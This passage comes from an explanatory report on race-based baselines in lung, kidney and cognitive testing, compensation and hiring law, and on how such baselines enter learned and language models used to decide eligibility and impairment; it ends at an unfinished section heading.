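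| | Measured volume | Per cent of expected, old equations | Per cent of expected, new equations | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black veteran | 2.5 litres | 75% | 69% | Rating rises from 10 to 30 per cent |
| White veteran | 2.6 litres | 68% | 72% | Rating falls from 30 to 10 per cent |
| Black applicant | 2.8 litres | 84% | 78% | No longer eligible |
| White applicant | 2.9 litres | 76% | 81% | Becomes eligible |

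Removing race from the equations changes how the same lung measurements are classified. Black workers gain when a low result brings money or treatment and lose when it disqualifies them from a job. The effects are reversed for white workers. A Black firefighter who no longer qualifies has been protected if men with his lung volume are less safe at fires, and wrongly excluded if they are not. Neither the old equations nor the new ones were designed to predict safety at fires.

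The American Medical Association publishes guides that many US states use to decide compensation for injured workers. According to Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race Based Lung Function Assessments*, a team of doctors persuaded the association to advise against using race in lung testing. The team also warned against relying too much on "objective" cut-offs, because a small change in the equation can move a worker from one side of a cut-off to the other.

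### Kidney function and the race coefficient

Healthy kidneys filter about 100 millilitres of blood plasma a minute. Doctors can measure this rate by injecting a tracer that only the kidneys remove and timing how fast it disappears. The test takes hours, so they usually estimate the rate from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when the kidneys fail.

Black participants in the studies behind the older equations had, on average, more creatinine in their blood than other participants with the same measured filtration rate. Researchers attributed this to greater muscle mass, with little direct evidence. An equation published in 2009 therefore multiplied the estimated rate for Black patients by 1.159, which made their kidneys appear to work about 16 per cent better than those of non-Black patients with the same creatinine level, age and sex. For years afterwards,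 many US laboratories kept using an older equation with a larger race coefficient of about 1.21.

In 2021 a joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation that omits race. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues checked it in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (2021) against tracer measurements from 4,050 people in 12 studies, about 14 per cent of them Black. The table gives the typical (median) error in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size.

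| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, with the race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the race coefficient would have doubled the size of the error for Black patients. Refitting the equation brought that error back to about its original size, but in the opposite direction, and made the estimates for everyone else less accurate. The difference between the two groups' errors grew from 3.2 to 7.5. All the equations still put at least 85 per cent of estimates in each group within 30 per cent of the measured value, so the loss of accuracy was modest.

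A second blood test, for the protein cystatin C, removed much of the problem. Nearly all cells produce cystatin C, so it depends less on muscle than creatinine does. An equation that used both substances, without race, was more accurate than one that used either alone, and it left a smaller difference between the groups. Many laboratories still report only the creatinine estimate, partly because they must pay for the additional test.

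### Waiting time for a kidney transplant

Patients in the United States can start building up waiting time for a kidney once their filtration rate falls to 20 or they begin dialysis. Waiting time largely determines who is offered a kidney from a deceased donor, so overestimating a patient's filtration rate can delay a transplant by years.

Consider two 55-year-old men, one Black with a creatinine level of 3.6 milligrams per decilitre and one white with a level of 3.4.

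| | 2009 equation | 2021 equation |
|---|---|---|
| Black man, creatinine 3.6 | 20.8 | 19.1 |
| White man, creatinine 3.4 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

Under the 2009 equation, the white man could join the transplant waiting list and the Black man could not, although the Black man had more creatinine in his blood. The 2021 equation gives the opposite result. A white patient whose kidneys are failing may therefore start to accrue waiting time a little later than he would have before.

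The national transplant network barred race-based estimates of kidney function in 2022. From January 2023 it also required hospitals to find Black patients on their lists whose eligibility the old equation had delayed, and to count their waiting time from when they would have qualified without the race coefficient. The Associated Press reported in April 2024 that more than 14,300 Black patients had gained an average of two years of waiting time, and that more than 2,800 of them had since received a transplant.

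Henry and Davenport had asked for a similar remedy in the NFL case, with claims dated from the original test. The transplant network could grant it more easily because a hospital could recalculate an old estimate from a blood result in the patient's file. The network did not take waiting time away from white patients whose estimates would have been higher under the new equation, but kidneys are scarce, so each credited patient moved ahead of others on the list.

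A lower estimate can also do harm. Doctors use the filtration rate to set doses of some cancer drugs and to decide who may donate a kidney. An estimate that is too low can lead to a weaker dose or the rejection of a healthy donor. Measuring the rate with a tracer is the cautious choice for these decisions.

### How the three cases differ

| | Outside check | Effect of dropping race on accuracy | Direct measurement as an alternative |
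|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive tests | Diagnosis, which partly depends on the tests; later decline; brain biomarkers | No clear change in predicting decline, but more false positives and fewer missed cases among Black people | None for earlier ability, unless the person took a test before the illness |
| Lung tests | Symptoms, new disease and death | Almost no change in ranking people by risk | Scans can show some diseases, but not how large a person's lungs would have been without them |
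| Kidney tests | Filtration measured with a tracer | A modest loss, mostly for people who are not Black | The tracer itself, or cystatin C as a cheaper substitute |

The kidney coefficient corrected the conversion of a blood result into a filtration rate, and a rate of 20 was equally bad for everyone. Researchers could check the coefficient's accuracy by measuring filtration with a tracer. Race norms like those in the Heaton tables instead change what counts as a normal result, so even a perfect measurement of a person's present memory would not show whether a race norm for memory was right.

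Lung tests fall between cognitive and kidney tests. Evidence that people with the same lung volume face similar risks of death supports using a common baseline to decide whom to treat, but it does not show how much lung function a worker has lost. When a miner claims compensation for lungs damaged by dust, the court needs to know how much air he could have blown out if he had never worked underground. Two men with equal volumes and equal risks may have lost different amounts if one had smaller lungs to begin with.

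Breathing tests taken at hiring can answer that question, and some dusty trades already require them. Without such a record, the choice of equation still determines part of the award, as it did for the football players.

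## What the law allows

In American law, the legality of a group-specific baseline usually depends more on how the score is used than on whether the baseline is accurate. An employer may not adjust hiring test scores by race, but a hospital may still use a formula that includes race if it checks the formula for discrimination. Three legal questions are easy to confuse: whether a scoring system may use a person's group label, whether it must avoid unequal results between groups, and whether its operator may collect the label to check for bias. An employer who leaves race out of a test may still reject far more Black applicants than white ones, and may not notice without a record of applicants' race.

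### Within-group scores for job applicants

The General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of tests of reasoning, perception and coordination, dates from 1947. The US Employment Service, part of the Department of Labor, used it to refer job seekers to employers. By 1980 the service had concluded that the battery predicted performance in almost every job. Gottfredson explains in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming*, a 1994 article opposing race-norming, that the service still expected employers to avoid the battery because hiring by raw score risked a discrimination claim. Black applicants averaged about one standard deviation below white applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below.

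From 1981 the service therefore ranked applicants within their own group. Staff converted the raw results into scores for five families of jobs, then turned each score into a percentile among Black, Hispanic or all other workers. The same result gave a Black applicant a much higher percentile than a white one, as in the earlier example of a raw score of 300. Employers received the percentile but not the applicant's group, and nobody told applicants that the groups had separate tables.

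The Justice Department threatened to sue in 1986, and the service agreed to stop expanding the scheme while a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed it. In the chapter *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* of its 1989 report, the committee found that a given raw score predicted about the same job performance whatever the applicant's race, though it tended to overpredict slightly for Black workers. But scores predicted performance only weakly, with an average correlation of about 0.3 with supervisors' ratings, so many people who would have done the job well failed the test.

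The committee illustrated the problem with 91 white and 45 Black carpenters who were already employed.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who failed the test | 11 of 71 (15%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Poor workers who passed the test | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 29 (17%) |
| People who passed but were poor workers | 9 of 69 (13%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

The test disadvantages Black carpenters in the first two rows but favors them in the last. The diabetes models produced the same conflict between accurate prediction and equal error rates. The committee thought it unfair that a weak test's errors should fall mostly on already disadvantaged groups, and recommended that the service keep adjusting scores.

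It also worked out how large an adjustment would give equally able workers the same chance. If *r* is the correlation between test and job performance and *m* is the gap between the groups' average scores, each minority score should rise by

(1 − *r*²) × *m*

With *r* at 0.3 and a gap of one standard deviation, the adjustment is 0.91 standard deviations. A perfect test would need no adjustment. In the committee's main scenario, 20 per cent of white applicants pass the cut-off and the minority average is 0.9 standard deviations lower. In that case, 4 per cent of minority applicants are referred on raw scores and 20 per cent on within-group scores. Switching to within-group scores lowers the correlation with job performance only from 0.22 to 0.20, but in a second scenario, where the test overpredicts the performance of Black workers, it falls from 0.23 to 0.18.

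The committee suggested changing the scheme to refer everyone who qualified on either ranking, so that no white applicant would lose a referral. Employers would see each applicant's within-group percentile, with the group named, and the applicant's chance of being a better-than-average worker. In the committee's example, this chance was 40 per cent for a Black applicant at the middle of the Black norms and 50 per cent for a white applicant at the middle of the white norms.

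Gottfredson objected that a weak test hurts low scorers of every race, but only Black and Hispanic applicants got the adjustment. When employers hire from the top of a list, the adjustment also helps the highest-scoring minority applicants most, and they were not the ones the test had wrongly failed. In her reanalysis of the carpenter data, an adjustment that let 14 of the 16 good Black carpenters pass would also let 17 of the 29 poor ones pass, up from 5, so more than half of the Black carpenters who passed would be poor workers. This result depends on a small sample and on supervisors' ratings, which may be biased, but it shows how an adjustment that barely changes the overall correlation can admit many people who do the job badly.

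### The 1991 ban

According to Gottfredson, the committee's reasoning entered the legislative history of a civil rights bill that the president vetoed in 1990. When the language became public, the sponsors of the 1991 bill were already denying that it was a quota bill, and they accepted a ban on adjusted scores. The resulting provision, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* (2011), bars employers from changing the results of employment tests, or setting different cut-offs for them, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It has no exception for an adjustment that makes the test more accurate.

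The provision is narrow in two ways. It does not cover norms for age or schooling, though other laws protect older workers. It also applies only to choosing or referring people for jobs and promotions. The NFL settlement used test scores to decide compensation, so its programme could still use race norms three decades after the Employment Service had to stop.

### Different fitness standards for men and women

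The ban covers sex in the same words as race, yet the FBI required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees 14. Jay Bauer passed everything else at the FBI Academy in 2009 but did only 29 push-ups on his last attempt. He had to give up becoming a special agent, and he sued.

The FBI tested 322 trainees in 2003 and set the minimums for each sex one standard deviation below that sex's average. About 84 per cent of the men and 84 per cent of the women met the push-up standard.

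| Event | Minimum for men | Minimum for women |
|---|---|---|
| Push-ups | 30 | 14 |
| Sit-ups in one minute | 38 | 35 |
| 1.5-mile run | 12 min 42 s | 13 min 59 s |
| 300-metre sprint | 52.4 s | 64.9 s |

A trial judge ruled for Bauer in 2014. He applied a test from *Manhart*, a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected a pension plan that charged women more because women on average live longer. Under that test, an employer discriminates if it would have treated the person differently had their sex been different. Bauer would have passed if he had been a woman, so the judge thought the answer was obvious.

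In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), the Fourth Circuit disagreed with the lower court. It reasoned that "equally fit men and women demonstrate their fitness differently", so requiring the same number of push-ups would demand a higher level of fitness from women. An employer may therefore set different standards for men and women if they reflect physiological differences and place an equal burden on both sexes. According to *Gender-Normed Physical-Ability Tests Under Title VII* (Levin, 2018), no appeals court had ruled directly on the question before. The equal-burden test was controversial, and courts had previously used it only for rules about employees' appearance and grooming.

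The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and in 2017 the FBI won in the Eastern District of Virginia (*Bauer v. Sessions*). The judge relied on the pass rates of more than 6,000 trainees between 2004 and 2012, which were about 99 per cent for both men and women. Bauer argued that the male trainees might be fitter compared with other men than the female trainees were compared with other women. The judge replied that the pass rates would then have diverged. But if later classes resembled the 2003 class, the rates would have matched anyway, because the FBI had set the standards so that the same share of each sex would pass. Race norms are circular in the same way when researchers check them on the people whose scores were used to set them.

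Better support came from outside the FBI. The Cooper Institute, which holds the largest set of American fitness data, put the 60th percentile for push-ups done in a minute by people in their thirties at 30 for men and 15 for women, almost exactly the FBI's ratio.

Bauer also pointed out that between 2005 and 2012 the FBI had dismissed 22 men and no women solely for failing the push-ups. The judge answered that this could be chance, and that Bauer had left out 2004, when five women failed the event. If a fifth of the trainees were women, as in 2003, the probability that all 22 people dismissed would be men by chance is less than 1 per cent. The push-up standard may therefore have been slightly harder for men, although very few trainees were dismissed solely for failing it.

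The ruling gives little help to defenders of race norms. It depends on physical differences between the sexes, whereas Heaton's group defends race norms as a proxy for schooling and income. Employment law also lets an employer argue that sex is a genuine requirement of a particular job, but does not allow that argument for race.

The ruling also does not require anyone to use separate standards. The Secret Service's *Applicant Physical Abilities Test* has one standard for all ages and both sexes. Under the U.S. Army's *Army Fitness Test*, in use since June 2025, soldiers in combat jobs need 350 points on a scale adjusted for age but not sex, while others need 300 points on a scale adjusted for both. The Army justifies holding men and women in combat jobs to the same standard by the physical demands of those jobs, which is a question of present ability. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth introduced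 a harder test for women in combat roles across the services. In *Hegseth Made the Fitness Test Harder for Women in Combat Roles*, Kehrt (2026) reports that almost all women Marines in those roles have met it.

### IQ scores in death-penalty cases

The 1991 ban does not apply in criminal courts, where, as Sanger described, some prosecution experts have raised minority defendants' IQ scores, a practice they call "ethnic adjustment". A 2020 California statute bars the state's courts from adjusting an intelligence score for race, ethnicity, national origin or socioeconomic status when deciding whether a defendant has an intellectual disability. In states without such a law, the judge decides whether to accept the expert's adjustment.

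California's ban also covers socioeconomic status, the usual substitute for race. An expert there cannot argue that a man scored 68 because he grew up poor and that his true score is 73. This suits the legal question, which is whether he is intellectually disabled, not how much ability he has lost. Dementia tests are meant to detect lost ability, and the same rule would prevent an examiner from allowing for bad schools.

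### Compensation

American courts have said little about race norms in compensation, partly because settlements end cases before judges rule. Brody dismissed the Black players' discrimination suit without deciding whether the norms were lawful, and the parties then agreed in mediation to remove them.

The closest precedent is *McMillan v. City of New York* (2008), in which the city wanted to base the future medical costs of a man paralysed in a ferry crash on the shorter average lifespan of Black men with his injury. Judge Jack Weinstein refused to allow the racial statistics, holding that they were unreliable and that using them would be unconstitutional. As with the NFL formula, a lower expectation for the group would have reduced what the defendant owed to an individual. But *McMillan* is one trial judge's ruling and does not bind other courts. Its constitutional reasoning also applies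 more clearly to courts and government agencies than to a private league.

### Medical tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act (2010) bans discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the US health department issued new rules under it (Federal Register, 2024), with a section on "patient care decision support tools". These include both software and paper flowcharts for deciding which patients to treat first, according to *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring. A table of race norms would also count if a doctor used it to make a diagnosis.

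Hospitals and clinics must make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. They do not have to stop using race, but a clinic that kept the old race-specific lung equations would need to examine how they affect its Black patients and have a good reason for keeping them. Because age is also listed, the clinic would have to review the age corrections on its memory tests too.

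The provision on decision-support tools in the 2024 rules is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the rules that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The department's notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list the decision-support provision among those affected.

The section applies to tools that support clinical decisions. The NFL formula was used to decide both payments and medical benefits, so only part of its use resembled a clinical decision. The section would have covered the programme only if it received federal money. It would cover a doctor who used the same scores to choose a patient's treatment at a federally funded hospital.

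### Unequal results and the 2025 order

An employer who uses no group label may still break the law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that a test that rejects far more Black applicants than white ones is unlawful unless it is related to the job, even if the employer meant no harm. Congress wrote this rule, called disparate-impact liability, into employment law in the same 1991 act that banned score adjustments.

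Federal agencies had adopted guidelines in 1978 for applying the principle. Under them, as reprinted in Corada's *General principles*, a selection procedure with an adverse impact counted as discriminatory unless the employer had validated it or met another of their conditions. As a rule of thumb, agencies took a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. In the committee's scenario for the General Aptitude Test Battery, 4 per cent of minority applicants and 20 per cent of white applicants were referred on raw scores, a ratio of one fifth.

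Since 1991, employers have therefore had to avoid unjustified gaps without adjusting anyone's score. They can show that the test measures what the job requires, choose another test, or lower the cut-off for everybody. Changing the selection process after seeing the results is risky. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer may take race-conscious action to avoid a disparate-impact claim only if it has "a strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable.

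On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to end disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and the Justice Department to start repealing the regulations behind them. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which investigates complaints of job discrimination, then closed its pending disparate-impact cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own rules against unequal effects in programmes it funds.

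The order could not repeal the statute, so a rejected applicant can still sue an employer over a test's unequal results, but she must pay for the case and gather the statistics herself. People harmed by federally funded programmes have less recourse. Since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), they can sue under the 1964 civil rights law's funding rules only for intentional discrimination, so they relied on federal agencies to act against unequal results. A benefits agency that wrongly rejects more Black claimants because it uses a common baseline now faces less federal pressure to explain why.

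The order did not make race norms easier to use. The 1991 ban still applies, and a government body that classifies people by race must still meet the strictest constitutional test. In practice, federal policy now favours a common baseline even when it produces large gaps between groups.

### Public benefits in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets special rules for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. Suppliers must examine the training data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination and design the systems so that people can oversee them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as many medical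 devices.

Unlike the American rule on medical tools, the Act generally leaves out formulas that people write entirely by hand, because its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its output. It would probably not cover a printed table like the NFL's, though it would treat a learned model that decided disability benefits as high-risk.

Older EU law, which the AI Act leaves in place, restricts the use of the group label itself. A directive from 2000 bans direct racial discrimination in social security and health care, with very few exceptions, so a benefits agency that expected lower scores from Black claimants would almost certainly break it. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's highest court struck down a provision that let insurers charge men and women different premiums on the basis of sound statistics, so accuracy does not justify using sex in insurance.

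### Collecting race to check for bias

Under the 1991 ban on changing scores, an employer may still record applicants' race and compare pass rates, as long as nobody uses race to alter a result. The American hiring guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations include a part on keeping records of a test's impact by race, sex and ethnic group. The FBI used this kind of record to defend its fitness test. Transplant hospitals also needed to know which patients were Black before they could correct those patients' waiting times.

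European data-protection law prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, and it protects health data, including memory-test scores, in the same way. The 2024 AI Act added an exception that lets suppliers of high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data, keep it from third parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

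Under these conditions a supplier could test whether its model wrongly rejects Black claimants more often than others, then retrain it or add a better measure of schooling. It could hardly run a separate baseline for Black claimants, because the system would need each person's race for every score. Some suppliers will also struggle to get data on race, since official statistics in countries such as France generally do not record it.

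## Group baselines in models that decide eligibility and impairment

A printed norms table shows which baseline it uses. The Heaton tables, for example, treat Black and white adults separately. A learned model has no such table. Its developers collect past cases, each with inputs (such as test scores and age) and a label (such as "impaired"), and fit a rule that predicts the labels as accurately as possible. A group baseline can become part of that rule without anyone choosing it.

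### How a group baseline enters a model

| Route | Example | Does deleting the race column remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Race as an input | An equation with a term for being Black | Yes |
| Separate models or cut-offs | A cut-off of 35 for one group and 30 for another | No, because the software uses race outside the model, to choose the cut-off |
| Scores standardised within groups | T scores from race-specific norms | No, because the adjustment happened before the model received the scores |
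| Inputs that reveal race | Address, voice or X-ray | No |
| Training labels | Past diagnoses that doctors made with race norms | No |

Three of these routes can amount to the same rule. Take the two-group example, in which healthy members of B average half a standard deviation below healthy members of A and the illness lowers scores by 1.5 standard deviations. Suppose one in ten people tested in each group is ill. The odds of illness are the probability that a person is ill divided by the probability that he is not. Given enough cases, logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, would arrive at

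log-odds of illness = 4.18 − 0.15*T* − 0.75*b*

Here *T* is the T score on A's norms, and *b* is 1 for members of B and 0 for members of A. The last term lowers the estimated risk of someone in B by as much as 5 extra T-score points would, since 5 × 0.15 = 0.75. The two groups' own norms also differ by 5 points, so a developer who deletes *b* but gives the model T scores from each group's own norms gets the same prediction for every person. Cut-offs of 35 for A and 30 for B, with no race term, also pick out the same people.

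The term "race-neutral" can therefore describe either an equation that omits race or scores that are unrelated to it. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026) point out in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* that race-specific lung equations produce scores that are unrelated to race, while the newer race-free equations produce scores that correlate with it. The race-free scores give a model more information about a patient's race than the old scores do.

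If the developer deletes *b* and scores everyone on A's norms, the model uses one equation for both groups, unless another input reveals the group, as address, surname and voice can. The fitting procedure keeps any combination of inputs that improves the prediction, and separating B from A improves it.

### Labels made with old norms

Suppose an agency trains a model on 10,000 past claimants, 5,000 each from groups A and B, of whom 10 per cent are ill. Doctors classed people in A as impaired if they scored below 35 on A's norms, and people in B if they scored below 30. Everyone in A who scored between 30 and 35 is therefore labelled "impaired", while everyone in B who scored in that range is labelled "healthy". About 294 people in A and 509 in B score in this range, including 96 in each group who are actually ill.

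A model that has only the test score gives each of these 803 people the same 37 per cent chance of the label "impaired". If the model also has an input, such as neighbourhood, that identifies the right group nine times out of ten, the chance becomes 84 per cent for people whose neighbourhood indicates A and 6 per cent for those whose neighbourhood indicates B. If the agency approves everyone above 50 per cent, it rejects nine in ten members of B in this range, much as the old norms did.

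An auditor who treats the doctors' labels as the truth can easily miss this. If the model reproduced those labels perfectly, the auditor would find no errors in either group, even though the model would miss 250 of the 500 ill people in each.

A model trained on the NFL programme's decisions from before 2022 would have had this defect. The programme's rescoring in 2022 changed nearly half of the results it covered. Medical records contain similar changes in scoring. Vyas and Levy (2026), in *From Recommendation to Reality*, count at least eight clinical algorithms that have dropped race since 2020. "Moderate impairment" in a Black patient's lung record from 2019 may therefore describe worse lung function than the same words in 2025. However, two medical societies kept race in their calculators for chest surgery and bone fractures, judging that removing it would reduce accuracy too much for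 underserved patients.

Some labels are scores on another test. *Developing and testing AI-based voice biomarker models to detect cognitive impairment* describes models trained on the voices, age, sex and education of 1,461 Japanese adults, who were recorded in three-minute interviews. The labels came from a memory test, on which 526 of the participants counted as impaired. Such a model can learn to imitate the memory test, including any norms the test uses, but it can't learn to correct those norms from these labels.

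### Race in addresses and X-rays

A person's surname and address reveal a good deal about their race. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used method that combines the US Census list of surnames with the racial make-up of a person's neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the person belongs to each of six groups. Health researchers use it to fill gaps in records, but a learned model given surname and address could make much the same inference.

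Models can also identify race from medical images. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reviews studies in which models identified patients' race from chest X-rays when doctors could not. In one study, a count of the pixels in each shade of grey was enough, without any visible anatomy. Part of the signal may come from hospitals rather than patients' bodies. *RadDiff* (2026) compared X-rays that a model had confidently classed as coming from white or Asian patients, and found differences in details such as where staff had placed catheters and breathing tubes.

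A model that can detect race does not necessarily use it. The preprocessing study cites evidence that models trained to diagnose a single disease carry about as much information about race as a model trained on everyday photographs. Researchers have to count errors by group to find out whether patients are affected.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) covers 133 models and 702,206 images. The models received images but not race, and each used one cut-off for everyone. Two American hospitals had recorded race for their chest X-rays. Within each hospital, none of the 117 chest models ranked patients significantly better in one racial group than in another. At the shared cut-off, though, false-positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at the first hospital and 54 at the second. In the typical model, the gap between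 the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false positives per 100 healthy X-rays at the first hospital and 6 at the second.

A common baseline produces this pattern in the two-group example. The groups were small enough that a moderate difference in ranking could have gone unnoticed. Training the underlying image models on equal numbers of X-rays from each race did not remove the gap in false positives. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the cut-off for each group before retraining a model. Setting separate cut-offs would mean using each patient's race, which many of the laws in the last section restrict.

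### Speech tests for dementia

A person's speech can show early signs of dementia, but it also reflects where they grew up and which languages they speak. In *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers*, Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026) tested a British system in which a virtual agent asks 14 questions and a model classifies the answers. The model classed 29 of 219 healthy people who spoke only English as impaired (13.2 per cent), compared with 67 of 202 healthy people who also spoke Somali, Chinese or a South Asian language (33.2 per cent).

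The gap between the groups appeared in models that used the speaker's words, especially in the memory, fluency and reading tasks. Someone who names fewer animals in her second language may look as if she is losing her memory. Models that used only the sound of the voice did not treat the groups significantly differently. Speech-recognition errors were not an obvious cause of the gap, since the software's error rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

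Nobody knows how many multilingual speakers with cognitive impairment the system would miss, because the study included none. Those the team met did not speak enough English to complete the test. A more lenient cut-off for multilingual speakers would reduce false positives but miss an unknown number of additional cases.

The missing cases also distort training. Pahar and colleagues' training data included some recordings from each multilingual group, all from healthy people. A model that recognised an accent could have learned to call everyone who had it healthy, which would have eliminated false positives in that group but missed every case. A US data set has the opposite problem. According to *The Voice of Equity* (Haghbin, Rashidi and colleagues, 2026), all its Mandarin recordings come from people with mild impairment, so a model can learn to give that diagnosis to anyone who speaks Mandarin.

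Haghbin and colleagues tested two models on this data set of 2,058 people. Both identified about 46 per cent of cases among people over 80, compared with 77 to 83 per cent among younger people. Giving more weight to under-represented groups during training raised the figure for people over 80 to 59 per cent in one model and 55 per cent in the other. The team could not check for differences by race because the data set recorded race for only about 8 per cent of participants.

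### Norms for brain scans

Researchers also build norms for brain measurements. Software measures the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, in many regions, and a model predicts the thickness for a healthy person of the same age and sex. A deviation score shows how far a person's measurement is from that prediction, as a T score does for a memory test.

Rutherford, Wolfers and colleagues (2024), in *To which reference class do you belong?*, built these norms with and without race, using scans of young American adults and older British adults. They compared deviation scores between racial groups in 148 regions, then tried to predict each person's race from all the scores together. They measured the accuracy of these predictions with a C statistic, where 0.5 is chance.

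| | Norms without race | Norms with race |
|---|---|---|
| Regions where Black and white people's scores differed, American sample | 51% | 5% |
| Regions where Black and white people's scores differed, British sample | 37% | 7% |
| Accuracy of guessing race, American sample | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of guessing race, British sample | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Adding race to the norms removed most of the average differences, but race could still be predicted from the scores at least as well as before. One likely reason is that the race term shifts the expected value in each region but does not change how the regions vary together, and a second model can use that pattern to predict race. The race term was also estimated from few Black people, about 36 in the American training set and 60 in the British one. A disability model that used these deviation scores would receive information about race whichever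 norms the agency chose.

Some researchers have called for removing race from such models, according to *Bioethical and critical consciousness in clinical translational neuroscience*. Removing race doesn't solve the problem of who was in the reference sample. British volunteers in the largest brain-scan collection are healthier and better off than the public, according to *Denoising diffusion networks for normative modeling in neuroimaging* (2026). *Population-specific brain charts reveal Chinese-Western differences in neurodevelopmental trajectories* found that norms from Western people predicted healthy Chinese people's brain measurements less accurately than Chinese norms did.

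Measuring software can introduce its own baseline. *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2025) compared automatic and hand-drawn outlines of the nucleus accumbens, a small structure deep in the brain. The hand measurements differed by race, but the difference disappeared from the automatic measurements when the software was trained on a demographically unbalanced set of scans. An agency that received only the automatic measurements would have no sign of the difference.

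### Old race adjustments in language models

Language models learn from text, including decades of textbooks that taught race adjustment as correct. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, invented 20,000 patients who varied in age, sex, creatinine level and race (Black or white). They asked three models to estimate each patient's kidney filtration rate, then fitted the standard kidney equation to the answers. The fitted equation showed the factor by which each model multiplied its estimate for Black patients.

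| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients |
|---|---|
| 2009 equation, with race | 1.159 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 |

GPT-4's multiplier for Black patients was almost the same as the 2009 equation's, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was closer to the previous equation's 1.21. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated a white patient's kidney filtration rate at 18, it would estimate the rate of a Black patient with the same results at about 22, which is too high to join a transplant waiting list, where the limit is 20. The same method showed that the models also adjusted their estimates of lung function for race.

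Their developers have since replaced all three models, so these figures do not describe current ones. The test is easy to repeat. An agency that wants a language model to read claimants' medical files could send it thousands of invented files that differ only in stated race and compare the answers. That would detect an adjustment triggered by a stated race, but would miss one triggered by a name or address unless the agency varied those too.

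### Calibration and equal error rates

When the illness is equally common in both groups of the two-group example, B's own baseline achieves both calibration (risk estimates that match the actual rate of illness in each group) and equal error rates. When it is not, a simple formula shows why they conflict:

odds that a person classed as impaired is ill = odds of illness before testing × (share of ill people classed as impaired ÷ share of healthy people classed as impaired)

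Suppose 10 per cent of claimants in group A are ill and 20 per cent in group B. If each group has its own baseline, the test classes 50 per cent of ill people and 6.7 per cent of healthy people as impaired in both groups, so ill people are 7.5 times as likely as healthy people to be classed as impaired. The odds of illness before testing are 1 to 9 in A and 1 to 4 in B, so the chance that a claimant classed as impaired is ill is 45 per cent in A and 65 per cent in B.

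An agency could instead use a calibrated model and class everyone above a single risk threshold as impaired. The table uses a threshold of about 25 per cent, the risk that corresponds to a T score of 35 in group A.

| | Group A, 10% ill | Group B, 20% ill, own baseline | Group B, 20% ill, same risk threshold as A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of illness at the cut-off | 25% | 44% | 25% |
| Healthy people classed as impaired | 6.7% | 6.7% | 16.9% |
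| Ill people classed as healthy | 50% | 50% | 29% |

To equalize error rates, the agency must require much stronger evidence of illness from members of B before paying them. If it uses a single risk threshold instead, healthy members of B get two and a half times as many false positives as healthy members of the other group. Mathematicians have proved that no rule can both equalize error rates and use a single risk threshold unless the illness is equally common in both groups or the test is perfect.

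The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a model that American courts used to predict reoffending. It did not use race. According to Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare*, among defendants who did not reoffend, it gave a medium or high risk score to 44 per cent of Black defendants and 22 per cent of white defendants. The company behind it replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups.

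Developers can push a model towards equal error rates during training, but this usually makes its predictions worse. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) tested the approach on 25 combinations of medical database, outcome and patient characteristic in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*. Penalising differences between groups made predictions worse within the groups in nearly every case. The diabetes models showed the same trade-off on a smaller scale.

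For a compensation claim, a single risk threshold fits the legal standard of proof better, since everyone must meet the same strength of evidence. Applying it requires an estimate of how common the illness is among each group's claimants. If that estimate comes from old diagnoses made with race norms, it will be too low for the group whose cases the norms missed.

### Models already in use

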